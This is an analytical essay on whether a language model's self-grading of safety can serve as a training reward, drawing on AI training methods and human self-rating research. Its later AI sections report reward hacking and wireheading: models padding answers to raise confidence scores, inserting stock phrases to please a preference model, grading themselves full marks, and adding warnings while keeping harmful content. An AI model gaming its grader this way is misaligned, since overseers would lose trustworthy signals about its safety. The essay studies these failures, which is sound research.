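# How far a model's grading of its own safety can be trusted as a training signal

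## What it means for a model to grade its own safety

A language model learns much of its behaviour from scores. It produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In several newer methods the model does its own scoring, and in some of these it judges whether its own answer is harmful and then learns from that verdict. A self-grade is a verdict or score of this kind on the model's own answer, action or disposition. Whether it deserves trust depends on how accurate it is at first and how its accuracy changes once training depends on it.

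Suppose someone asks a model for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, set out a training method that would handle the request as follows. The model writes eight answers. The same model then judges whether the request is harmful and whether each answer is harmful. A safe answer to a harmful request earns +1, and a harmful answer to a harmful request earns −1. If the model judges the request itself to be safe, the scores are +0.5 and −0.5. (The model also judges whether the answer fits the request. If it does not, a safe answer's score changes sign, so that refusing a harmless question does not pay.)

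The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model, as the one answering requests, is the policy, and training shifts it towards answers with more reward. Ding and colleagues used a variant that compares each answer only with the other answers to the same request, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model judges six of its eight wifi answers safe and two harmful. The average is 0.5, so the six get about +0.58 and become more likely, while the two get about −1.73 and become less likely. If one of the six is actually a working guide to the break-in that the model wrongly judged safe, it also gets +0.58 and becomes more likely, along with the refusals.

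No person or second model takes part in the scoring. The reason to expect it to help is that models often recognise harm better than they avoid it. Ding and colleagues gave seven models 500 disguised harmful requests, and one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, identified every request as harmful but answered only 21% of them safely. This is evidence about judging requests, but whether the answer to a harmful request scores +1 or −1 depends entirely on how the model judges that answer, which is a different task and may well be harder.

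### Four ways into training

The wifi request comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Constitutional AI*, describes a procedure that the AI company Anthropic developed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. It starts with a model that people have trained only to be helpful. Given a prompt written to draw out something harmful, this model gives a harmful answer, such as recommending a (fictional) hacking app for the wifi request. The trainers then append an instruction to identify what is harmful in the answer, and the model writes a critique saying that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. A further instruction asks for a rewrite, and the rewritten answer advises against the idea. The cycle runs four times per prompt, each time using one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, which together make up the "constitution".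 Anthropic did this for 182,831 prompts and then trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A "feedback model" is given both answers and a principle, with a multiple-choice question about which answer is less harmful. Its probabilities for the two options become the label, so a close call gets a label near 50 percent. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 100 percent, and the trained models learned to give more extreme responses. Anthropic therefore limited those probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. The labels are combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a preference model, which gives any single answer a score that serves as the reward. Crowdworkers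 found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels.

Only the critique is a self-grade in the strict sense. The feedback model is typically a separate, plain pretrained model, so it is a judge (a language model that scores or compares answers, its own or another's) rather than the policy grading itself. By the time reinforcement learning begins, its judgments have also been used to train a preference model that no longer changes. Much of Constitutional AI is therefore one model supervising another, though people often describe it as a model supervising itself. The approach is still in use. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's new constitution to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses", and it describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as trained towards the values in that document.

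Self-rewarding training uses the model itself as the judge instead of a separate one. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and used human-made examples to teach it both to follow instructions and to score answers. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers, scored each three times from 0 to 5, and averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, which was discarded if their scores tied. The model was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser and needs no numerical reward. The improved model wrote and scored the answers for the next round, so its judging changed along with its answers. The first such round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The scoring instructions award a point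 each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. None of these criteria concerns harm, so the results are evidence about how helpful the answers were, not how safe.

A more direct method is to use the self-grade as the reward, and in SDGO it is the whole reward. Outside safety, *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer health questions and check each answer against about eleven criteria from a benchmark that physicians annotated. Each criterion carries points, some of them negative, and the reward is the sum of points earned divided by the total of the positive ones, kept between 0 and 1. *AudioRSI* (2026), on reasoning about sound, instead has a copy of the model compare each line of reasoning with the others in its group, and adds the average result to an ordinary reward for getting the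 answer right.

The last way is to reward a model for its confidence or for agreement among its answers, without asking it for a verdict. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a model for its confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word-piece, or token. The more those probabilities differ from an even spread over the whole vocabulary, the higher the reward. They also tried having the model solve a maths problem several times and treating its most common answer as the correct one. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, applied the confidence idea to safety. Their reward is $-\bar{H}$, where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. In Llama-3.1-8B, safe refusals of disguised harmful requests had an average entropy of 0.48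 and harmful answers 1.16, so rewarding low entropy mostly rewards refusals.

Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier safety training, which trains models to refuse until a few refusal patterns hold most of the probability. If that is right, the reward contains no information about harm beyond what the earlier training put there, and a model that gave a harmful answer with high confidence would earn a high reward for it. The term "self-rewarding" can therefore mislead. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for instance, the "self-reward" is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, so a result about "self-rewarding" may be about the model's confidence and involve no judging of the answer.

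### What a grade can get wrong

One kind of error is leniency, the average amount by which a rater's scores exceed the true scores or those of an outside rater. An outside rater is any assessor other than the one being assessed, whether a person, another model or an objective test. In the health study by Ye and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B gave its own answers to the hard questions an average of 0.288, about twice the 0.147 given by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model acting as outside rater. Yet the two models agreed with physicians about equally well on whether an answer met a given criterion, at 0.670 for Qwen3-32B and 0.709 for GPT-4.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

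That second comparison is nearer to discrimination, which is how well a rater separates good answers from bad ones, whatever its average score. A grader can be lenient and still discriminate perfectly, for example if it adds 0.14 to every correct score. A scheme like SDGO's subtracts the group average, so the extra 0.14 would not affect the training signal. It would still mislead anyone who used the score to judge how good the answers are, or to decide whether a model passes a threshold for release.

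For safety, the most useful measure of poor discrimination is the false-pass rate, the share of unsafe answers that a judge accepts. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to it for Jev, a commercial safety judge that gives a probability of harm. Of 267 answers that humans had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 (11.2%) with high confidence. It never confidently flagged a harmless answer, so all its confident errors were false passes, the kind that matters most if the judge's output is used as a reward. Jev is an outside rater, so the figure doesn't measure self-grading, but it gives an idea of how many harmful answers a purpose-built judge misses.

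Even a grade that shows no leniency and discriminates well may measure the wrong thing. An answer can look safe without being safe. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, had small models critique and revise their own harmful answers after removing the models' habit of refusing. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem correctly, then added warnings and left the harmful content in place. A grader that responds to warnings would give the revised answer a higher grade. The opposite failure is an answer that is safe only because it contains nothing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives this as the reason not to reward safety alone, since the model may learn to refuse every query.

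Even if neither failure occurs, "safe" still needs a definition. Lee and colleagues ask Jev whether the response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. OpenAI's scheme in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores from 0 to 1 how closely the output follows a written content policy, and combines this with a score for helpfulness. An answer can follow a policy exactly and still help cause harm that the policy's writers did not think of.

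### A grade that training pushes up

All of this applies to a grade that is recorded once and not used in training. Its errors are then fixed for a given grader and set of answers, and researchers can estimate them from a sample of human labels. But when the grade becomes the reward, training favours whatever scores well, whether the score comes from safety or from a grading mistake.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Zhao and colleagues saw this in mathematics when they trained a model to raise its confidence, as measured by a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. Its confidence score went up, its answers got much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. In the same experiment, this did not happen when the score came from the current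 version of the model instead of the frozen copy. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version in safety training, where models trained too long against the preference model put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their responses to hostile prompts.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use "wireheading" to mean interference with the measuring process itself, and treat it as a subset of reward hacking. The term goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored food. In the paper's setup, a model writes an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. The model can therefore get full reward by writing any answer followed by a 1, without having to fool a judge. As a comparison, Africa and Ting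 ran the same two steps but took the reward from an outside score, so the model still graded itself but its grade did not affect the reward. This cleanly isolates the effect of using the grade as a training target rather than only as a measurement.

A model's own verdict can serve as the reward in two different ways. Africa and Ting's training acts on the text of the grade as well as on the answer, so it directly pushes the grade upwards. In SDGO and the health study, the same model also gives the verdict, but the reward applies only to the answer, so there is no direct pressure to write a higher grade. Training on the answer can still shift the verdict, since the same weights produce both, and the policy can still find answers that the judge rates too highly.

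In either arrangement, a rising reward cannot show whether the model is getting safer. Testing that requires a held-out check, a measure of truth or safety used only to audit training. Lee and colleagues, for example, had two additional judges score the answers during training and left their scores out of the reward.

### When harm is rare

A grader's quality is usually reported as the share of verdicts it gets right. For safety, this number can be nearly worthless. If 100 of 10,000 answers are unsafe, a self-grader that passes 98% of the safe answers and 90% of the unsafe ones is right about 97% of the time but catches only 10 of the unsafe answers.

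| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Unsafe answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All answers | 9,792 | 208 | 10,000 |

The grader is right about 9,712 of the 10,000 answers (97%), but it catches only 10 of the 100 unsafe ones. A grader that passed every answer would be right 99% of the time. Grading lowers the share of unsafe answers only slightly, from 1% of all answers to 0.92% of those that passed. The grader's flags are also unreliable, since 198 of the 208 flagged answers are harmless.

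A check for leniency would also miss the problem. The grader accepts 97.9% of the answers and 99% are in fact safe, so the judge–truth gap (the share a judge accepts minus the share that are really safe) is about −1.1 percentage points. On average, this grader is slightly too strict. Its only problem is that it distinguishes poorly between safe and unsafe answers, as its false-pass rate of 90% shows. On a test in which half the answers are unsafe, its accuracy drops to 54%, while its false-pass rate stays at 90%.

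Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a flag earns 0. Safe answers earn 0.98 on average and unsafe ones 0.90, so the reward slightly favours safe answers. But these averages don't show which unsafe answers are flagged. If the ten flagged in every hundred are openly menacing and the ninety that pass are calm, well-organised instructions, training can remove the ten and leave the ninety. The pass rate then rises, but the false-pass rate on the remaining unsafe answers is 100%.

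### Why safety is harder to check than arithmetic

Much of the recent training in mathematics and programming gets its rewards from programs that compare the model's answer with the correct one or run tests on its code. Shen and colleagues say they turned to confidence because safety lacks anything similar, citing the "absence of universal standards and reliable content validators". They also lacked such a check when evaluating their results, which they did partly with another language model as judge. Ding and colleagues used a GPT-based judge. A second judge is a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Lee and colleagues found that Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety classifier, missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed about three.

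When unsafe answers are rare, the accuracy figure is misleading, and checking the model's grades requires a large random sample. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 200 will contain about two unsafe ones, too few to estimate a false-pass rate. Testers therefore use prompts chosen to produce unsafe answers, as in the set behind Jev's 11.2%. This gives them enough unsafe answers to estimate the rate, but the results don't show how often harm occurs in use.

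Someone also has to decide what the label should reward. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to pick the less harmful of two responses, which favoured evasive ones like "I can't answer that". For the 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The measured difference in harmlessness between the assistant trained only to be helpful and the one trained to be harmless as well was much smaller than before. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the new instruction, but Anthropic had also switched to a different pool of workers and changed how it trained the models, which may also have contributed.

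Some judges have a label for uncertain cases. Qwen3Guard, one of the two held-out judges in the Jev study, sorts answers into safe, unsafe and controversial. Lee and colleagues counted the controversial answers as safe so that the measure would cover only clear harm. Another team could reasonably count them as unsafe, and might then get a different false-pass rate from the same judge and answers.

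## Studies comparing people's self-ratings with ratings by others

According to Nieminen and Boud's *Student self-assessment* (2025), a review of five decades of reviews, the first reported study of whether students could predict their teachers' marks appeared in 1932. In the 1970s some educators hoped to replace teachers' marks with students' own, but the plan failed partly because the two agreed only modestly. Researchers have also made similar comparisons for employees, athletes, language learners and doctors.

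Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, collected 22 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies that compare people's ratings of their own ability with an outside measure such as a test score, a grade or a supervisor's rating. The meta-analyses report agreement as a correlation, r, which is 1 if self-ratings rise exactly in step with the outside measure and 0 if there is no linear relation. The average correlation was .29, with a standard deviation of .11 and a range from .09 to .63. Mabe and West's 1982 meta-analysis, one of the 22, also found an average of .29, though its individual results varied widely and agreement was better under some conditions than others. Another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found .32.

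### What a correlation of .29 means

Suppose someone picks two people at random and bets that the one with the higher self-rating is also the better performer. A coin toss would win half the time. If self-ratings and performance are jointly normal (the usual bell curve, in two dimensions), the bet wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which is 59% for r = .29 and 72% for r = .63. The table applies the formula to some of Zell and Krizan's figures.

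| What people rated | r | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language skills | .63 | 72% |
| Academic ability (average of seven meta-analyses) | .33 | 61% |
| Job performance | .22 | 57% |
| Medical skills | .22 | 57% |
| Memory | .15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills | .09 | 53% |
| Average of all 22 | .29 | 59% |

The worst performers matter most for safety, and a correlation of .29 looks even weaker for them. On the same assumptions, about 30% of the worst-performing tenth would give themselves an above-average rating.

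The language figure is an outlier. Zell and Krizan point out that learners get constant feedback, and that it is easy to check whether someone knows a word or pronounces it correctly. But .63 is probably too high, because it comes from fewer than 2,500 people. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, a later study of more than 68,500 people, found .466, or about 65% of pairs. Agreement in that study depended on whether learners had explicit criteria for rating themselves and whether they had been trained to do it. Nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying, are at the bottom of the table. People make such judgments all the time but rarely find out whether they were right.

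Zell and Krizan also looked at what improves agreement. Agreement was .28 for questions about a specific skill, such as shooting free throws, and .18 for general questions, such as those about athleticism. It was .30 when the outside measure was an objective test and .22 when it was a person's judgment. It was .32 for familiar tasks and .26 for unfamiliar ones, and .32 for simple tasks and .20 for the most complex. These differences are all in the expected direction, but each comparison draws on only two to eight meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan ran no significance tests. The gains are also small. Asking a specific question instead of a general one raises the chance of winning the bet from 56% to 59%. *How smart do you think you are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2012) similarly found that people estimated their intelligence more accurately when the question named a group to compare themselves with.

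Self-ratings were only slightly more accurate when people made them after doing the task, correlating .29 with performance, compared with .27 for those made beforehand. Zell and Krizan's explanation is that people with a low opinion of their ability experience the same task as harder, so doing it confirms what they already believed. This matters for any scheme in which the grade comes after the answer, because having the finished work in view apparently doesn't make people much better at grading themselves.

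### Doctors and managers

Judging professional work is closer to judging safety than a vocabulary test is, because usually nobody has an answer key. Overeem, Wollersheim and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of physicians' professional performance*, had 146 physicians in Dutch hospitals rate their own work on a nine-point scale. For each physician, six or seven colleagues, about as many nurses and other staff, and about 15 patients did the same. The self-ratings correlated .06 with the colleagues' ratings, .08 with the staff's and .07 with the patients'. The three outside groups correlated between .21 and .35 with one another. (One item asked colleagues whether the physician recognises his or her own limitations. The average answer was 8.13 out of 9.)

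The physicians were volunteers who chose the colleagues and staff who rated them, and nearly all the ratings were close to the top of the scale. When almost everyone gets an 8 or a 9, there is little real variation, which lowers correlations. But this also lowers the correlations between the outside groups' ratings, and those stayed above .2.

Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, reviewed 17 studies containing 20 comparisons between doctors' self-ratings and an outside measure. Thirteen comparisons showed little, no or an inverse relationship, and seven showed a positive one. This count can't establish that doctors usually have no insight into their own competence, because small studies can miss a weak correlation. One of the thirteen, from a study of 67 New Zealand general practitioners, found a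 correlation of about .2 between self-ratings and test results, which is too weak to be statistically significant in a group that size. Even a correlation of .29 needs about 47 participants to reach significance, and seven of the 17 studies had fewer. A true correlation of .22, which Zell and Krizan list for medical skills, would produce much the same count.

Small samples do not explain all of the review's findings, though. In one of its larger studies, 93 practitioners said how confident they were about injecting a knee joint and then injected a model knee. The more confident practitioners tended to do worse (r = −.25). Even in one of the seven "positive" studies, the doctors who considered themselves most sensitive to patients' emotions were less accurate than their colleagues at recognising distress. Davis and colleagues were most worried that, in several of the studies, the least skilled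 doctors also assessed themselves least accurately.

There is much more evidence for ordinary jobs. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) combined 115 samples, with almost 38,000 employees in total, and found a correlation of .22 between employees' ratings of their own work and their supervisors' ratings. It also measured leniency, which most of this literature leaves out. In Western samples, employees rated themselves 0.32 standard deviations higher than their supervisors did, which puts the average self-rating above roughly 63% of the supervisors' ratings. This modest bias varied with the context and with the content and format of the rating scale.

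A supervisor's rating is still an opinion. In *Comparison of virtual reality development centers and 270-degree evaluations*, Baczyńska, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared self-ratings with observed behaviour instead. They put 64 mid-level managers through a simulated power-plant breakdown in virtual reality, with decisions such as which city districts to cut off, while trained psychologists recorded what the managers did. Each manager, their boss and two co-workers also filled in a questionnaire about the manager's competence at work.

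Outside ratings correlated between .25 and .40 with behaviour in the simulation on all five competencies. Correlations for self-ratings were close to zero on three competencies and negative (−.29) for managing people. Self-ratings correlated more strongly than outside ratings only for cooperation (.33 against .27), a difference that means very little in a group this small. The comparison also somewhat favours the outside raters, because Baczyńska and colleagues dropped managers whose three outside raters disagreed too much, leaving 52. The dropped managers are presumably the ones outsiders judge least accurately.

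### Traits that others judge better

Whether people judge themselves better than others do may depend on the trait. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed the Self–Other Knowledge Asymmetry model, which sorts personality traits by observability, or how far a trait shows in behaviour, and evaluativeness, or how good or bad it is to have the trait. The model predicts that people judge themselves better on traits that hardly show, such as anxiety, and that others judge them better on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence.

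To test this, Vazire had 165 participants rate themselves, collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers, and measured the traits in the laboratory. In one measurement, which Vazire describes in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), participants gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders looked for nervous movements in the video. Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, and friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two did not differ in accuracy for talkativeness and assertiveness, although Vazire's model gives friends the advantage on these traits because they are easy to observe.

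In Vazire's research, friends and family consistently rated participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves. Their ratings still distinguished between participants better than self-ratings did, and the people they praised most scored highest on the objective measures. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire described self-ratings on these traits as "all over the place", with some people overestimating themselves and others underestimating themselves. Subtracting a fixed amount from every self-rating would therefore not correct them.

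None of these studies asked people how safe they are, but few traits could be more evaluative, since hardly anyone wants to be dangerous. Vazire's model would therefore favour outside judges, who also see effects of a person's behaviour that the person may miss. But whether someone intends harm, or would do harm if nobody were looking, is at least as hard to observe from outside as anxiety. The person has the best information about this and also the strongest reason to answer too favourably, so the model's two predictions conflict. Vazire's results do not settle which prediction would hold, because self-ratings and friends' ratings were each more accurate on different traits.

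The most closely related evidence is somewhat more favourable to self-ratings. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* compared people's ratings of their own moral character with ratings by peers who knew them well, and found moderately high agreement. The agreement remained after the analysis controlled for peers' tendency to assume that others are like themselves. People rated low in honesty and guilt-proneness, whether by themselves or by their peers, also reported or showed more delinquency and unethical decisions. So self-ratings of something close to safety can be informative. However, these participants had little obvious reason to hide a bad character from a researcher.

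### Errors in the outside ratings

Errors in self-ratings only partly explain their low agreement with outside ratings. Supervisors and colleagues make mistakes too, and random error on either side lowers a correlation. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{R_s R_o}$, where $R_s$ and $R_o$ are the reliabilities of the self-rating and the outside rating (the share of the variation in each that is not noise). If these were .8 and .5, even perfectly self-aware people's ratings of themselves would correlate only .63 with their supervisors' ratings. An observed correlation of .29 would then imply a true correlation of about .46.

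The noise in outside ratings can be considerable. *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence*, a meta-analysis of ratings by supervisors and peers, found that raters at the same level of an organisation disagree as much as raters at different levels. In Overeem and colleagues' study, the true variance in colleagues' ratings was 0.06 and the residual variance 0.42, so only about an eighth of the variation in a single colleague's rating reflected real differences between physicians. Averaging six or seven colleagues brings that to about a half. (The paper puts the reliability with five colleagues at .70. The usual formula, applied to its own variances, gives about .42.)

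Correcting for noise raises the correlations but doesn't change the conclusion much. Heidemeier and Moser's rises from .22 to .34. In the ten meta-analyses for which Zell and Krizan had both figures, the average rises from .27 to .35, which increases the chance of picking the higher performer of two people from their self-ratings from 59% to 61%. For the Dutch physicians, correcting for noise in colleagues' ratings raises the correlation from .06 to about .09. Outsiders may also agree with one another because they all know the same reputation, in which case their agreement doesn't prove them right. The Dutch study had no objective measure that could rule this out. Vazire's laboratory tests and the power-plant simulation are more convincing on this point because both compared outsiders' ratings with behaviour that someone else had measured.

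A correlation also cannot detect uniform inflation. If five employees deserve 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and give themselves 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1 even though every rating is two points too high. Zell and Krizan acknowledge this limitation, so their .29 does not show whether people overrate themselves. Baczyńska and colleagues read the negative correlation for managing people as a sign that managers underestimate their ability, but it shows only that those who rated themselves higher tended to do worse. Finding out whether people overrate or underrate themselves requires comparing averages on the same scale, and Heidemeier and Moser's 0.32 comes from such a comparison.

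### What carries over to models

The design of these studies carries over best to models. A researcher can collect a model's grades of its own answers, another judge's grades of the same answers and, where one exists, an objective measure, and then report leniency and discrimination separately. The human results also suggest what to vary, such as whether the grader gets specific criteria or a general question. Specific criteria seem to help people, but only experiments on models can show whether they help models too.

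The .29 correlation does not carry over to a model grading its own answers, because it measures how well self-ratings rank different people, whereas a training method like SDGO needs one model to rank several of its own answers to the same request. Some people habitually rate themselves too high and others too low, which distorts a ranking across people even if each person knows which of their own efforts was best. A single model's habitual generosity would cancel out when training compares its answers with one another. A model could therefore rank its own answers much more accurately than the human correlations suggest. It could also do worse, since the answers may differ less from one another than people do.

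The causes of lenient self-rating may also differ between people and models. Vazire and Carlson trace people's blind spots partly to missing information and partly to motivated distortion, especially for very desirable or undesirable traits. The human studies give no reason to think that a language model wants to think well of itself. A model can be lenient without that motive, as Qwen3-32B was when it scored its own health answers about twice as high as the outside rater did, but its leniency would then have to come from how it was trained or how it reads its own text. Missing information also matters less when grading a written answer, because a model and an outside judge can read exactly the same words, whereas a person and a friend know different things about that person. If the model still grades its own answer more leniently, the gap must come from a difference between the graders.

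## Studies of human self-ratings when a reward depends on them

Most people in those studies gained nothing by rating themselves highly. But when a model's self-grade is used in training, a high grade affects what the model learns. The closest human equivalents are self-ratings that help decide who gets a job, a pay rise or a diploma.

### Job applicants

Employers often give job applicants personality tests, in which applicants mostly rate themselves on things like how organised or calm they are. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) compared people's scores when told to make a good impression with scores when told to answer honestly. That shows how much people can raise their scores, but not how much they do when a job is at stake. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) addressed this by pooling 33 studies that compared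 real applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.45 puts the average applicant above about 67% of non-applicants. These differences were smaller than those in the 1999 study, so applicants apparently don't exaggerate as much as they could.

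The traits with the largest differences between applicants and non-applicants changed for some jobs, such as sales. Birkeland and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants inflate their ratings on the traits they think the job requires.

Comparisons between applicants and non-applicants can mislead, because conscientious people may apply for more jobs. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) avoided this problem by pooling 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. People scored moderately higher as applicants. The gap was larger when they took the test as applicants first, perhaps because people who have already given frank answers are reluctant to contradict them.

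People differ in how much they inflate their scores, which an average like this doesn't show. In *Do applicants fake?*, between 30% and 50% of applicants had raised their scores, depending on how strict the statistical cutoff was. If everyone added the same amount, the ranking of applicants would not change. But suppose applicants fall into two equally conscientious halves, and one half adds 0.9 standard deviations while the other adds nothing, which also averages 0.45. If the employer hires the top tenth, about 84% of the people hired will be exaggerators. The real share is probably lower, because Hu and Connelly found that scores varied slightly less among applicants, not more, as in this example. Still, picking the highest scores favours people who inflate them, and training that reinforces a model's highest-graded answers has the same weakness.

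### Managers and teachers

People also rate others more leniently when the rating has consequences. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) pooled 22 experiments that varied the purpose of job appraisals, with a combined sample of 57,775. Ratings that would affect pay or promotion, for example, were a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. The gap was larger in real workplaces and when practising managers rated real subordinates. These managers would not receive the pay rise themselves, but Jawahar and Williams suggest that they may have wanted to avoid giving bad news or to motivate a weak performer.

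In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied the Regents Examinations, which students in New York must pass to finish high school. Until 2012, teachers graded the exams of students at their own school. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the important cutoffs are 55 and 65. Too few students scored just below each cutoff and too many at or just above it, whereas with honest grading the number of students should change smoothly from one score to the next. From this distortion, Dee and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers in New York City inflated 43.9% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all core exams. High-stakes tests for younger students, which the state graded centrally, showed no such pattern.

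Teachers needed to add at most about five points, so the average score rose by less than 0.3 points out of 100. Anyone comparing averages would have seen almost no leniency, even though nearly half of the students who should have narrowly failed were passing.

The schools had safeguards. Graders followed detailed instructions, and two of them scored each essay independently. Maths and science exams with scores between 60 and 64 also had to be scored again, which gave teachers another chance to find the points a student needed to pass. When the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring narrow fails in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80%, so re-scoring by teachers with a stake in the result had apparently made the problem worse. Manipulation disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

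Dee and colleagues argue that the rewards schools received for good results cannot explain the pattern. Scores on a 2001 chemistry exam already bunched at the cutoffs, before New York began judging high schools by their results in the 2002–2003 school year. They think teachers mainly wanted to help their students. If so, a grader who cares about a grade's consequences can be biased without getting anything in return.

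### What hospital staff report about washing their hands

Hand hygiene is one of the few safety behaviours for which researchers have both self-reports and direct observations. In *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022) asked 93 physicians and 225 nurses in six German hospitals how often they disinfect their hands at each of the five moments when the World Health Organization says they should. Infection-control staff also observed 3,392 of these moments during ward rounds.

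| Moment | Physicians, reported | Physicians, observed | Nurses, reported | Nurses, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before touching a patient | 81.0% | 56.9% | 82.4% | 65.0% |
| Before an aseptic task | 93.4% | 31.7% | 92.7% | 55.5% |
| After exposure to body fluids | 98.0% | 52.0% | 96.4% | 63.0% |
| After touching a patient | 87.5% | 75.2% | 87.8% | 74.2% |
| After touching the patient's surroundings | 71.1% | 55.6% | 76.8% | 67.2% |

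Both groups overstated their compliance at every moment. More worryingly, a hospital that relied on these reports would not know where its problems were. Physicians complied least before aseptic tasks, such as changing a dressing, but reported their second-highest compliance there. Nurses complied more than physicians at four of the five moments, but the two groups reported almost the same rates.

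Fewer than a third of the staff answered the questionnaire, and Lamping and colleagues could not match answers to individuals, so the people who answered may not be the people the observers watched. The observers also worked openly, which probably improved behaviour and made the measured gap smaller than the true one. The gap varies a lot between studies. Lamping and colleagues cite a Thai study in which staff reported 82.4% compliance and observers saw 23.2%, and another German study in which the figures were 76.9% and 74.9%. In *Comparison of Perceived and Observed Hand Hygiene Compliance in Healthcare Workers*, observers saw 27% compliance among physicians and 29% among nurses, who generally believed they followed the rules.

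The German study offered no reward for a high figure, so people can overrate their own safety without one. Lamping and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that people don't know their own rate and guess something close to the general level, which is too high for the things they rarely do. This can't fully explain the overrating, because it also predicts that people will underrate themselves on the things they do most reliably. In the study, people overestimated their rate by more than 12 points even for hand hygiene after touching a patient, the behaviour they performed most reliably.

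### Not knowing, wanting to look good and being paid to

A self-rating can be too high for at least three reasons: the person may not know the truth, may want to look good, or may be rewarded for looking good. *Examining the impact of impression management context and self-monitoring* (1996) isolates the effect of the reward by comparing situations with and without one. It attributes to self-deception the inflation that occurs without a reward, and to impression management the extra inflation that occurs when high self-ratings are rewarded.

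Wanting to look good can also keep people from learning about their own ability. *Self and Superior Assessment* (Fisher and Russ, 1986) describes an experiment in which counselling students took an intelligence test and a preference questionnaire with no right answers, then could choose which one to score. Of the students who rated their own ability highest, 72% chose the intelligence test, while 67% of those who rated it low chose the questionnaire. The self-ratings had no relationship to measured intelligence, so many students in both groups were wrong about what they would have learned. Fisher and Russ also cite an experiment in which people received feedback from two sources and found the one that called their work very good more credible than the one that called it merely acceptable.

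### Expecting a check

Fisher and Russ report that in Mabe and West's 1982 meta-analysis, self-ratings agreed better with outside measures when people had experience rating themselves, when they knew that someone might compare their ratings with objective measures, and when they compared themselves with other people instead of an absolute standard. Agreement was also better among people with high intelligence, a record of achievement and a belief that they control what happens to them.

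Fisher and Russ were unimpressed because agreement stayed low even when several of Mabe and West's favourable conditions held. But in *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device*, employees who rated themselves under the favourable conditions did not rate themselves leniently, and their ratings agreed with their supervisors'. Some of that agreement may come from halo error, which is letting one overall impression decide every separate rating.

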